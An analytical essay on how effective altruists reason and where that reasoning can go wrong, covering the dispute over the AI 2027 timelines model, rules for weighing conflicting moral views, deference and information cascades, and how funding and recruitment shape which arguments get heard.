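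In June 2025 titotal, the blogger who had simulated the optimiser's curse and who works as a computational physicist, published a long critique. It showed that this curve has a strange property. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then infinitely many doublings take

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. If an AI started with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, its horizon would reach 15 minutes after about 44 months and grow from there to infinity in the last month. When somebody ran the modellers' code with that absurd starting value, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

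The simulation had not revealed this because the modellers varied many inputs but kept the 10% fixed. Varying it would have helped, but it would not have resolved the more basic problem of which type of curve to use. Titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers, and both fitted about equally well. One became infinite by 2030, while the other had reached only a few months by then. The forecast therefore depended on arguments about which shape was right, and titotal thought the modellers had offered very few.

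Titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it implied AI tools had sped up AI research since 2022 far more than the modellers believed. This was due to a bug, and in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the modellers accept that fixing it alone delays the median date by nine months. They paid titotal and another critic $500 each. After all the corrections the two critics prompted, plus a few the modellers made themselves, one forecaster's median in the simpler method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

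They kept the superexponential curve and now thought they should have given it more weight. They argued that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, so if such an AI is possible, the trend must bend upwards at some point. This is a reasonable argument for some upward bend, but not for a bend of 10% per doubling that begins immediately.

The two sides also disagreed about how to use a weak model. Titotal objected to people basing life decisions on one, and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The modellers replied that everyone's plans assume something about when AI will have large effects. A student who ignores AI when deciding whether to spend years at law school is assuming that it will not transform legal work soon. The modellers thought that combining a model with intuition was better than using intuition alone. In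 *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed titotal's scrutiny but thought titotal demanded too close a match with past data.

#### What has happened since

At first, AI progress was slower than AI 2027 predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put it at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and by July they had raised this to about 75%. Progress was still fast enough to surprise them, and in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. According to *METR Time Horizons*, time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

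The forecasters also changed their method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", partly because no one knows which horizon corresponds to full automation. They added two other ways to set the threshold for full automation, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the methods share the rest of the model, and the same people chose the inputs, so their agreement adds less support than three independent estimates would. The forecasters thought they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they had mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing. A METR researcher's simpler model, based on theirs but with only eight parameters, had put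 the near-complete automation of AI research at about 2032.

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that on this measure the world was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. All of them now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress.

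The model had serious faults, but its headline forecast may still prove close to right. Anyone who took titotal's critique as evidence that such AI was decades away drew the wrong lesson, and titotal had not claimed this. But recent progress doesn't show that the 2025 curve was right, since the new forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate of what is happening inside one company. Correcting a model by hand for unknown errors is also hard. The original model gave December 2028, but Lifland distrusted it enough to choose a personal median of 2030, and in August 2026 still thought 2030 looked more accurate. Three months later, Lifland's forecast was closer to the model's date.

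### Should one argument be allowed to decide?

Karnofsky proposed a more general defence against fragile models in a 2014 essay, *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*. In *sequence thinking*, a person breaks a decision into questions, makes a best guess about each, and accepts whatever follows from the guesses. In *cluster thinking*, a person considers what several perspectives recommend and gives more weight to the more robust ones. Karnofsky thought sequence thinking was good for finding and explaining ideas, but preferred cluster thinking for final decisions.

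Extreme numbers have more influence in sequence thinking than in cluster thinking. Suppose a shaky argument implies that one cause is 100,000 times better than another. In sequence thinking, that number outweighs everything else, even after a large discount for doubt. Cluster thinking gives the argument no more weight than a shaky argument that the cause is 10 times better, which limits the damage a single structural mistake can do.

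Part of the case for cluster thinking is that people who combine several perspectives tend to predict better than those who rely on one big theory. But this evidence supports averaging the predictions of different models, not choosing the option that most models favor. Suppose a funder has ten equally plausible models. Grant A saves 10 lives in all ten, while grant B saves nobody in nine and 1,000 people in the tenth. A funder who goes with the majority of models will choose A, which does better in nine of the ten. A funder who averages the predictions will choose B, which saves an expected 100 lives against A's 10. Following the majority would also lead most people not to insure their homes.

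Karnofsky's approach makes more sense as a rough form of shrinkage. The 1,000 is the figure most likely to contain a large error, and if a sceptical funder cuts it to 50, B's average falls to 5 lives and A wins. The remaining disagreement is about how far to cut. Someone who caps every argument at "10 times better" will be protected from many bad arguments, but will also miss any cause that really is 1,000 times better. This could be a serious mistake, since Dragicevic's figures suggest that health programmes alone may differ by factors of thousands. The weights in cluster thinking also come from judgement, which leaves as much room for wishful thinking as Karnofsky's intuitive priors did.

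### When the choice of method decides the ranking

Comparisons between causes also depend on a rule for what to do when moral views conflict. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities argued in 2025 that the evidence for any such rule is too weak to justify much confidence in a ranking of causes. That evidence consists mostly of philosophical arguments and intuitions about cases, which thoughtful people dispute and no experiment can settle. Different rules can also lead to radically different recommendations.

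In a hypothetical example, a donor is unsure which of three moral views is right and scores three projects by how much good they would do according to each view.

| Moral view | Donor's confidence | Mosquito nets | Pandemic preparedness | Shaping the far future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now count | 40% | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| The next few generations count too | 35% | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| All future people count equally | 25% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

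The donor could use any of these rules:

- Follow the view that seems most likely to be true. Nets win.
- Multiply each score by the donor's confidence in the view and add up the results. Shaping the far future wins, with about 252 against 31 for pandemic preparedness and 9 for nets.
- Let the views vote on each pair of projects, with votes in proportion to confidence. Pandemic preparedness wins, because it beats nets by 60% to 40% and the far future by 75% to 25%.

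The second rule also assumes that one unit of good on one view equals one unit on another. If the donor instead rescales the scores so that the best project on each view scores 10, pandemic preparedness wins under that rule too. The donor's moral confidence and factual beliefs are the same throughout.

A simulation that varied the scores by 20% in either direction would keep producing whichever winner the rule had already selected, so it would not reveal any of this. The donor might then mistake the stable result for strong evidence. Tools such as Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament help because they let people change the rule and see whether the result changes.

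Davis's argument counts most against a funder who puts nearly everything into one cause because of a single way of combining moral views. It counts less against a funder who has practical reasons to specialise, such as expertise that would be expensive to build elsewhere. It doesn't imply that funders should divide money equally between causes, since equal division is another rule that would need a defence. Some rankings are also still more certain than others. For example, curing 2,000 people of blindness beats training one guide dog on almost any view and under any rule.

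### What would be lost without the numbers

Linchuan Zhang, whose post on motivated reasoning criticised several impact estimates, warned against responding to these problems by calculating less. An organisation that stops publishing calculations may be as biased as before, and outsiders will find it harder to tell. Thorstad, one of the community's most persistent academic critics, has also defended cost-effectiveness analysis and regretted its decline among effective altruists. Critics of longtermist projects in particular have few published estimates to examine.

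The *AI 2027* dispute supports Zhang's point. Titotal could find the bug, and trace the infinite horizon to one fixed number, because the modellers had published their code. If they had written only that superhuman coders seemed likely within a few years, nobody could have found a nine-month error. Similarly, because Carlsmith states his premises, Thorstad can object to two of them and readers can work out how much depends on those two. But this openness helps only if somebody checks the work. Titotal's critique was almost as long as the document it criticised, and almost a million people had visited the *AI 2027* website by the time it came out.

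The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks calculations should inform people's judgement, but that judgement should sometimes overrule them. Anyone shown a proof that 1 = 0 can be confident that it contains a mistake before finding it. Chappell thinks people should treat a rough calculation in favour of theft or murder similarly, though with less certainty, because its author has probably left something out. It is hard to know when to overrule a calculation. A surprising result may come from a faulty model, but effective altruism began with surprising results that its supporters think were correct, such as the enormous differences between charities. If people may dismiss any calculation that conflicts with their expectations, calculations will rarely change their minds.

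Readers of Chappell's argument raised a different problem, that people repeat estimates such as GiveWell's $5,500 per life saved without saying how uncertain they are. Chappell replied that GiveWell calls the figure an estimate and that anyone who wants the details can look them up. Another reader compared it to a mechanic's quote. A customer quoted $1,000 should expect that the bill might be $1,200, but would be right to complain about $2,000. By that standard, a single figure for mosquito nets is misleading without its range, because GiveWell's own range is so wide. A single figure is even more misleading for a project that will probably fail. If a project has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody, it saves 10 people on average, but the most likely number is zero. A donor who hears only "10 lives" can't tell this project from one that reliably saves 10, and so has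 no reason to ask where the 1% came from.

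## When does deferring to others make a group less accurate?

Most people who use a figure like that 1% never ask where it came from, and often they are right not to. *Deference* means adopting a belief because others hold it, without assessing the reasons for it. A donor with an hour to spare can't check the trials of mosquito nets, but GiveWell's staff have spent years on them. If they disagree about nets, GiveWell is more likely to be right. Researchers have to defer too, since hardly anyone who compares pandemics with AI is an expert on both.

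Deference becomes a problem for a group when people treat borrowed opinions as fresh evidence.

### One opinion, heard three times

Suppose Ana spends a month studying a cause that is equally likely to be promising or not, and concludes that it is promising. Judgements like hers are right 70% of the time. Ben and Carla trust her and adopt her view. A newcomer then meets all three. If each of them had investigated separately and reached the same conclusion, the odds in favour of the cause would be (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, and the newcomer could be 93% confident that it is promising. But only Ana investigated, so the newcomer should still be 70% confident.

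Ana can make the same mistake. If she hears Ben and Carla recommend the cause a year later and has forgotten that they got the idea from her, she will mistake her own opinion for two independent confirmations.

Effective altruists try to prevent this *double counting* by separating a person's *independent impression* from the belief they hold after considering others' opinions. An independent impression is what the person would believe without considering those opinions. It can include facts and arguments learned from other people, but not the mere fact that they hold a view. Suppose Ben's own reading leaves him 40% confident in the cause, and his trust in Ana raises this to 60%. He should act on the 60%, but if he tells people only that figure, anyone who has already talked to Ana will count her opinion twice. He can avoid this by giving both numbers and explaining the difference.

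*Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) reviews models in which people repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions. They end up counting the same opinion many times, and well-connected people gain the most influence from this double counting. In two experiments, the group's estimates leaned towards the first guesses of the people with the most connections, but in another, this kind of averaging could not explain the results.

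### How a cascade starts

In an *information cascade*, people rationally copy earlier choices one after another, so their private evidence is lost to the group. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* how a cascade can mislead a group even when everyone in it reasons perfectly.

In their simplest model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something, such as a new cause, that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person sees what earlier people chose but not why, and also has a private signal, which is right 70% of the time in this example. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

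1. The first person follows their own signal.
2. The second person can infer the first one's signal from the choice. If their own signal agrees, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and they toss a coin.
3. If the first two people made the same choice, the third copies them whatever their own signal. The first person's signal favoured that choice and the second person's probably did too, which outweighs a single signal against it.
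4. The fourth person knows that the third would have copied regardless, and so learns nothing from the third choice. The fourth person therefore copies as well, and so does everyone after them.

If the first two people chose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. The table gives the chances for the first two people.

| First two signals | Chance | What follows |
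|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49% | A cascade on the right answer |
| First right, second wrong | 21% | Half the time a right cascade, half the time a fresh start |
| First wrong, second right | 21% | Half the time a wrong cascade, half the time a fresh start |
| Both wrong | 9% | A cascade on the wrong answer |

The first two people therefore start a right cascade 59.5% of the time and a wrong one 19.5% of the time. In the remaining 21% of cases the next two people face the same odds, so a long sequence ends up wrong with probability 0.195/(0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%. For signals that are right with probability p, the general formula is

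P(right cascade) = p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

If 100 people reported their signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong about once in 65,000 times. When they choose one after another instead, the hundredth person sees 99 earlier choices but is right only 75% of the time, hardly better than the 70% they would manage alone.

The 25% figure depends partly on the assumption that people flip a coin when their evidence is evenly balanced. If they followed their own signal instead, two matching choices would always reflect two matching signals, and the sequence would go wrong only about 16% of the time. They would be just as likely to be right themselves, and everyone who comes later would benefit.

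Putting a slightly better judge first can make a group less accurate. Suppose the first person is right 71% of the time and everyone else 70%. The second person then has reason to copy the first even when their own signal disagrees, and so does everyone after that. The group is therefore right 71% of the time instead of 75%. A leader whom everyone copies improves the group's accuracy only if they are right more than 75% of the time. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues note in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, which kept the junior judges from simply following the senior ones.

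### When people publish their reasons

Cascades of this kind arise because people see others' choices but not the evidence behind them. If people could also see the evidence, it would accumulate, and a long sequence of people would almost certainly settle on the right answer. Effective altruists publish long explanations and spreadsheets, so the model's assumption that only choices are visible often fails for them.

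They also like to state probabilities, which give more information than a yes or no. Suppose the first person says "70%". If the second person's signal agrees, they will say "84%", and if it disagrees, "50%". Anyone listening can work out what the second person saw, so no evidence is lost. According to the 2021 survey, cascades generally don't form when people can adjust their choices slightly in response to their own evidence.

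But many important choices are yes or no. A student takes a job in AI safety or doesn't, and a funder approves a grant or rejects it. Someone who reads only the conclusion of a report learns little more than someone who sees only the choice.

Cascades are also easy to break, because everyone in one can work out that it rests on the evidence of a few early people. Bikhchandani and colleagues found that a single public signal, even one weaker than each person's private signal, can make people think for themselves again. Effective altruists have published criticism of their own priorities for more than a decade. If their ranking of causes were a pure cascade, some of this criticism should have broken it. People may still hold on to a ranking for other reasons, such as having built careers on it.

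According to Zollman, groups in experiments on this situation do waste much of their information. People depart from the theory in two ways that partly offset each other. They sometimes follow their own evidence when they should copy others, which helps the people after them. But they also treat each later member of a cascade as if that person added something new, which again counts the same evidence twice.

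### Would researchers do better if they talked less?

Sharing data may mislead a group, just as sharing opinions can. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) uses computer simulations to show that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with an example about doctors. An old drug works for 50% of patients. A new one works for 50.1%, but the doctors don't know whether it is slightly better or worse. Each doctor begins with a random opinion, gives 1,000 patients the drug that seems better, then updates that opinion using their own results and those of their contacts. They repeat this many times.

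If every doctor gives up on a new drug that is better than the old one, nobody collects more data on it and the mistake becomes permanent. One unlucky batch of results can cause this when every doctor sees all the results. If each doctor instead hears only from two neighbours in a ring, some will miss the bad news and keep testing the drug.

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with other numbers and found that the ring's advantage soon disappeared. With ten doctors, the advantage was under 2 percentage points when the new drug worked for 51% of patients, and they could detect none at 52.5%. They also tried larger groups at the original success rate of 50.1%. A fully connected group of 100 doctors chose the better drug 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. The ring of 100 chose it every time but took 1,977 rounds.

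The effect is substantial only when there are few researchers, little data and options that are hard to tell apart. Research on causes fits this description rather well, and one could argue that effective altruists are one of the few groups that should worry about the effect. But the doctors in the ring succeed because they keep receiving data about the new drug. People who study the risk of human extinction get almost no comparable data, so talking less won't help them.

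Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that researchers can share all their results and still keep exploring, provided that some of them continue to work on unpopular options or that the group demands more evidence before it drops one. In a related model, better-connected groups outperformed less-connected ones when members often tried the option that looked worse.

### When people see one another's guesses

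*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested how seeing other people's estimates affected 144 students in Zurich. In groups of 12, the students answered six factual questions, such as how many murders there had been in Switzerland in 2006. They estimated each answer five times and earned money only for being close to the truth. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's estimates for others, and neither for the rest.

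When students saw the others' answers, their own answers became much more similar and they grew more confident, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate.

The crowd's collective error fell slightly, although the paper's title suggests that the crowd became less accurate. An invented example shows the harm more clearly. Three people guess 4, 10 and 16, and the truth is 13. After they see one another's guesses, they say 8, 10 and 12. Their average is 10 both times, so the group's estimate is no more accurate. But their guesses are now closer together, and an outsider who sees three answers between 8 and 12 will probably rule out 13.

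Deference still made two of the three people more accurate as individuals, and the third no less so. The following identity, which uses squared errors, always holds:

error of the group's average = average individual error − spread of the guesses

In the example, the average individual error falls from 33 to about 11.7 and the spread from 24 to about 2.7, while the group's error stays at 9. Deferring can therefore make a person more accurate without making the group more accurate.

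In another experiment, which *On the graph theory of majority illusions* summarises, social influence improved both people's estimates and the group's average when everyone had the same number of contacts. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect depended on people's first guesses. When a few of these were wildly high, groups did better if some members had more influence than others, but when the guesses were spread more evenly around the middle, groups did better if everyone had equal influence.

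Giving an influential person more weight can make a group more accurate because a few absurd guesses can ruin a simple average. The Zurich students' first guesses about murders averaged 838, when the true number was 198. An influential person is unlikely to have made one of the absurd guesses, so giving that person more weight makes the average more sensible. But a group can get much of this benefit without deferring to anyone. Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean, which gives very large guesses less weight and was 174 for murders. Estimates of existential risk often differ by factors of a hundred or more, so a simple average of them would have the same weakness.

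### Should people trust experts over themselves?

On the separate question of whom an individual should believe, Gregory Lewis, who warned about suspicious convergence, defended a strong form of *epistemic modesty* in 2017. Lewis argued that a view isn't more likely to be true just because it is yours. If a thousand people are as well placed to judge as you are, you should give your own opinion about a thousandth of the weight, and where there are experts, you should mostly believe what they do. Lewis thought people could still form and report their own impressions while acting on the consensus, which would avoid the double counting that misled Ana's friends.

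John Halstead argued in his 2021 post *Deference for Bayesians* that experts often answer a different question from the one a decision-maker is asking. Many report only what published studies have established, and leave out theory, common sense and evidence from related fields. Suppose a panel says there is no evidence that a vaccine works in people over 65, because the trial enrolled few of them. This doesn't mean the panel thinks the vaccine fails at 66. Someone who knows that it works well at 60 can reasonably expect it to work at 66 too, without claiming to know more about vaccines than the panel.

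Halstead's objection is a better reason to read experts carefully than to overrule them. It is strongest when experts follow strict rules about what counts as evidence, and weaker when they give an overall judgement.

### The Bank of Japan

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for decades, rejects modesty altogether. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, he argues that experts can be badly wrong for years if nobody who could correct the mistake would gain from doing so. His leading example is the Bank of Japan. He had concluded from reading economics blogs that the bank was printing too little money, costing the country trillions of dollars. In 2013 a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, began printing far more. Yudkowsky wrote that Japan's real output, which had been falling, then grew by 2.3%, and he took this as proof that an amateur had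 correctly identified the bank's mistake.

Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics (Part 6)*, thinks the episode shows the opposite, citing Matthew Barnett, who checked the official figures. Apart from the global recession, output had not been falling before 2013. It grew by about 2% that year, but Barnett could see no change in the trend after Kuroda arrived. Unemployment was already falling, and kept falling at much the same pace. Even Scott Sumner, the economist whose blog Yudkowsky had relied on, thought "trillions" seemed excessive.

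This refutes Yudkowsky's proof but not his whole claim. Sumner also said that the new policy had raised Japan's output. A flat trend doesn't rule that out, because growth might have slowed without the extra money. The bank may well have made a serious mistake, but a single year's growth figure couldn't show it.

The example is also a poor test of modesty, because Yudkowsky was deferring too. He had decided that Sumner understood the Japanese economy better than the bank did, and had not built his own model of it. The disagreement is therefore about whether an amateur can tell which expert to trust. One success could not show that, even if everyone agreed it was a success. Testing it would require listing every time Yudkowsky sided with a blogger against an institution and counting how often the blogger was right.

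#### Extraordinary claims

Thorstad draws the general lesson from the case that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, as the astronomer Carl Sagan put it. This follows from Bayes's rule. Suppose a claim has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, and someone finds evidence that is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Such evidence is strong by most standards, but it raises the claim's probability only to about 2%.

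Thorstad's other example is the economist Robin Hanson, who gives substantial weight to the idea that some UFO sightings involve real and amazing devices from secret groups on Earth or beyond it. Thorstad complains that Hanson dismisses the usual explanation, that witnesses make mistakes, in a few lines and tells anyone who disagrees to pay more attention. Thorstad asks whether effective altruists have better evidence for their own extraordinary claims, such as the claim that humanity's risk of extinction is very high now but may soon fall by many orders of magnitude.

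The question is fair, but two bloggers' arguments about Japan and UFOs aren't enough to answer it. People also disagree about which claims are extraordinary. The same evidence that took the first person to 2% should take someone who starts with a probability of 10% to 69%. Thorstad calls the claims extraordinary because most observers do, so the argument already relies on deference by assuming that their opinions are a good starting point.

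### When insiders know more

If outsiders know that a group has studied a question for years and still don't believe its conclusion, their disbelief is evidence too. Followers of a movement often say that outsiders would agree if they knew the arguments, but this is a weak defence, since astrologers also know the arguments for astrology better than astronomers do.

Insiders sometimes know how a group came to its view, and this can justify trusting it more than outsiders do. Suppose a researcher puts some risk at 10%. Before doing any work, half the people in the field would have said 10% and the other half 2%. One investigation in ten finds evidence strong enough to move someone from 2% to 10%, and the same evidence would move anyone who began at 10% higher. An outsider who hears only the 10% should think it nine times as likely that the researcher started there as that evidence changed their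 mind, so the outsider should barely change their own estimate. A friend who remembers the researcher saying 2% knows that the evidence was strong, and should change their estimate much more.

By the same reasoning, insiders should sometimes trust their group less. A member has good reason to adopt effective altruists' view of a risk if they started with ordinary views and changed them after research, but should give more weight to what people outside the group think if the group held its unusual view from the beginning. However, people also change their minds because their new friends all say the risk is 10%. From the outside, this looks the same as being persuaded by evidence, and the person may not know the difference either.

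### Trusting the community's leaders

*Disciplined iconoclasm*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that when effective altruists go wrong, they usually show too little respect for the expert consensus. Someone can make this mistake and also defer too much, by dismissing outside experts because a respected insider does.

Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 1)* (2023) describes how deference might make effective altruists less accurate as a group. Anyone can post on the EA Forum, but a few celebrities are much more likely to be read and believed. If readers trust them too much, weak claims go unchallenged, opinions converge too early, and writers start to cite famous people's opinions as evidence. Funders can add to the problem by amplifying the views they like. Thorstad questions whether Yudkowsky deserves such trust, given his record of confident predictions that turned out wrong. Thorstad offered these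 points as a preview of later posts, not a full defence, and did not measure how much anyone defers.

By contrast, *Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics* (2026), by a blogger who works for the research organisation Forethought, defends effective altruists' reasoning. The blogger once wondered whether people had adopted the community's main ideas because they were catchy, but became more confident after getting to know its leaders and finding William MacAskill and Toby Ord brilliant and unusually careful. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* took more than a decade of full-time work, and many people tested its arguments before publication. The blogger also argues that effective altruists were right early about AI and pandemics, and about longtermism when few others accepted it.

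One commenter objected that longtermism is a commitment about values, so it can't serve as proof of good judgement. Only someone who already accepts it will count it as a success.

The blogger's impressions are evidence that MacAskill and Ord are worth listening to, and suggest that both are well above the level of the 71% judge whom everyone copies to no benefit. But the blogger also says crowds are wiser than individuals, and takes comfort in how much the leaders discuss their views with one another. Discussion can expose bad arguments, but it also makes people's opinions less independent, and crowds are wise largely because their members' opinions are independent. MacAskill and Ord founded Giving What We Can together and have shared ideas ever since, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two equally careful people who had never met.

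The same essay's author writes that they would not trust their own unaided judgement about which existential threats are the largest, and that they are glad not to have to. That attitude is sensible for one person, but if most effective altruists share it, a poll in which thousands of them rank AI first would mainly record the opinions of the few people they all trust.

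## Do funding, recruitment and publishing habits skew which arguments are heard?

Such a poll would also leave out everyone who looked into the community's priorities, was not persuaded and went elsewhere. *Argument selection* is the distortion that arises when people who hold one view are more likely to work on a question and speak about it. It can mislead a listener even when every speaker is honest and has thought about the question independently.

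Linchuan Zhang illustrated this with cryptocurrency in a 2021 post on motivated reasoning. A friend who worked in cryptocurrency trading had noticed that almost every startup entering the business had a plan that made sense only if the price of bitcoin rose at least fivefold. If a hundred clever people's initial guesses about bitcoin are noisy but right on average, polling all of them would be a decent guide. But the people who start companies and explain to everyone else why bitcoin matters are mostly optimists, so anyone who learns about it from people in the industry will hear a much rosier view.

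The same thing can happen with a charitable cause. Suppose $1,000 given to some cause does 10 units of good, and a hundred people estimate this with unbiased errors that have a standard deviation of 5. Those whose estimates exceed 15 take jobs in the field. About 16 people do, and their estimates average 17.6. If ten thousand people had looked into the cause, about 1,600 would have joined, and their estimates would still average 17.6. A newcomer who talks to more insiders therefore becomes more confident in an estimate that is too high. This is the optimiser's curse again, with people being selected instead of programmes. A listener could correct for it by finding out how many people considered the field and turned it down, but those people seldom write about it.

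An imbalance in a group's make-up matters when people joined or stayed because of their opinion on the question at issue. Zhang pointed out that if nearly all the leaders of effective altruist organisations had the same star sign, that would be no reason to doubt their ranking of causes, because star signs don't affect what people think of malaria.

### Who joins and who leaves

Advice about working in effective altruism is an obvious example. Zhang observed that most of the prominent arguments for taking these jobs come from people who have them, or from their friends. Zhang accepted the arguments after what felt like an independent assessment, but thought the community would be dishonest to ignore where they came from.

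Staff departures can also affect which arguments are heard. In the comments on the *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report*, someone who had been one of 80,000 Hours' largest donors from 2014 to 2018 disputed that the organisation was neutral between causes. The donor wrote that each employee might be open to changing their mind, but that one who came to doubt the priority of AI would probably leave, and 80,000 Hours would carry on as before. An employee, replying in a personal capacity, said that the organisation does revise its rankings, but agreed that whether it could manage a change that large was a good question.

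Suppose 20 people work at such an organisation, and new evidence persuades five of them that its cause is overrated. They resign, and it hires five applicants who believe in the cause. Staff surveys taken before the evidence appeared and after the new hires joined would both show unanimous support, even though a quarter of the original staff had changed their minds.

The donor was predicting what employees would do and gave no count of actual departures. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, is a prominent counterexample. Berger spent years on its global health work and at first doubted that reducing risks from AI was as important or tractable as colleagues believed, but stayed. In the organisation's letter for 2025, Berger wrote that people who expected rapid AI progress had made much more accurate predictions. But Coefficient Giving funds many causes, so a sceptic about AI could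 work there on malaria instead, an option that an organisation with a single cause can't offer.

### What concentrated funding might do

Much of the community's money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Their foundation, Good Ventures, supplied roughly four-fifths of the $1 billion or so that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025, and other donors supplied a little over $200 million. According to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026), Coefficient Giving is the largest single funder of "meta" charities, which do good indirectly, for example by raising money for other charities.

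The couple's share of all effective altruist funding is harder to work out. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) combines several grant databases, but one reader pointed out that many other foundations support the same charities and that nobody has settled which of those foundations count as effective altruist.

In *Epistemics (Part 1)*, Thorstad praises effective altruists for supporting scholarship but argues that their money distorts research in three ways:

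- **Prestige.** Donors have set up institutes at Oxford and Cambridge and offered $100,000 in prizes for papers at a single conference symposium. This makes some authors and topics look more respectable than their scholarship alone would.
- **Topics.** Scholars who would rather study something else move to AI safety or existential risk because the jobs are good and involve no teaching.
- **Opinions.** Published views drift towards those that funders like. Some scholars may flatter funders deliberately, but funders can cause the same drift innocently, by rewarding work that rings true to them.

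The evidence is strongest that funding and recruitment influence which topics people study. Coefficient Giving published a detailed list of the technical AI safety research it wanted, and its spending in that field rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS has grown from five fellows in its first cohort to around 100 per cohort now, and it reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. But every funder of research, including governments, pays people to study what it considers important. This misleads people only if they treat the number of researchers in a field as evidence that the field deserves that many.

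On prestige, Thorstad lists what donors spent but doesn't measure whether the spending made anyone more impressed. Some philosophers seem not to be, since leading journals have rejected some of Thorstad's papers criticising effective altruism. Thorstad reported in a later comment that the most common reason was that editors or referees found the criticised views too weak to deserve a reply. One editor feared that publishing even a "critical takedown" might lend the views legitimacy.

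### Do critics pay a price?

The effect on opinions is the most serious charge and the hardest to check. Carla Zoe Cremer's *Democratising Risk* (2021) describes the response to a paper that Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote criticising the dominant approach to existential risk, which they called techno-utopian. The paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. Some people tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared it would offend important funders. Senior scholars told the pair privately that people who criticised central figures could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Others thanked them for the paper but asked not to be named. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether these fears were justified.

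Several funders replied in the comments. William MacAskill offered to help find money for in-depth criticism, and the head of EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of many donors, was also interested in funding it. Another grantmaker promised that writing such a paper would not count against anyone. Another commenter wrote that whoever had predicted the funders' anger did not speak for Open Philanthropy. Some readers blamed the hostile reception on the paper itself, which they thought covered too many topics and made too many claims without arguing for them.

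Cremer's account is good evidence that people held back, but it doesn't show that any funder punished anyone. Even unfounded fear can skew a debate, because a scholar who wrongly expects to lose a grant over a paper may not write it. Zhang once listed about a dozen organisations that independent reviewers should assess and left out Open Philanthropy, because nearly every researcher in the community seemed too dependent on its money to assess it independently.

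Thorstad's own experience has been better. *New blog* (Thorstad 2022) announced a series of criticisms of effective altruism while Thorstad was working at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre with close ties to the movement. *Reflective Altruism*, Thorstad's request for $1,000 on the funding site Manifund to run the blog, passed its target within 12 hours. Austin Chen, who made the largest grant, disagreed with the blog on many points but thought it helped keep effective altruists honest. Thorstad's CV also lists two grants from 2023: $24,460 from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund for a summer diversity programme and £20,000 from the Centre for Effective Altruism for an event.

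So funders did not cut off one of their best-known critics. But Thorstad is a professional philosopher with other sources of income, and the blog costs very little to run. A better test would be someone whose whole salary comes from the funder they want to criticise, but nobody can count any criticism that such people decide to keep to themselves.

### What sponsors do to medical research

Medical researchers can measure the influence of sponsors directly, because companies with opposite interests often test the same drugs. Oostrom (2024) did this for antidepressants and antipsychotics in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*. Wyeth, the maker of Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing the drug with Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in only one of the three trials that others paid for. Overall, a drug looked 49% more effective against the same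 rivals when its manufacturer sponsored the trial.

Oostrom found no sign that sponsors had designed their trials to favour their own drugs. Most of the gap arose because trials were less likely to be published if the sponsor's drug did badly. The gap shrank after leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. This is an almost pure example of selection in which arguments are heard, since every trial could have been honest.

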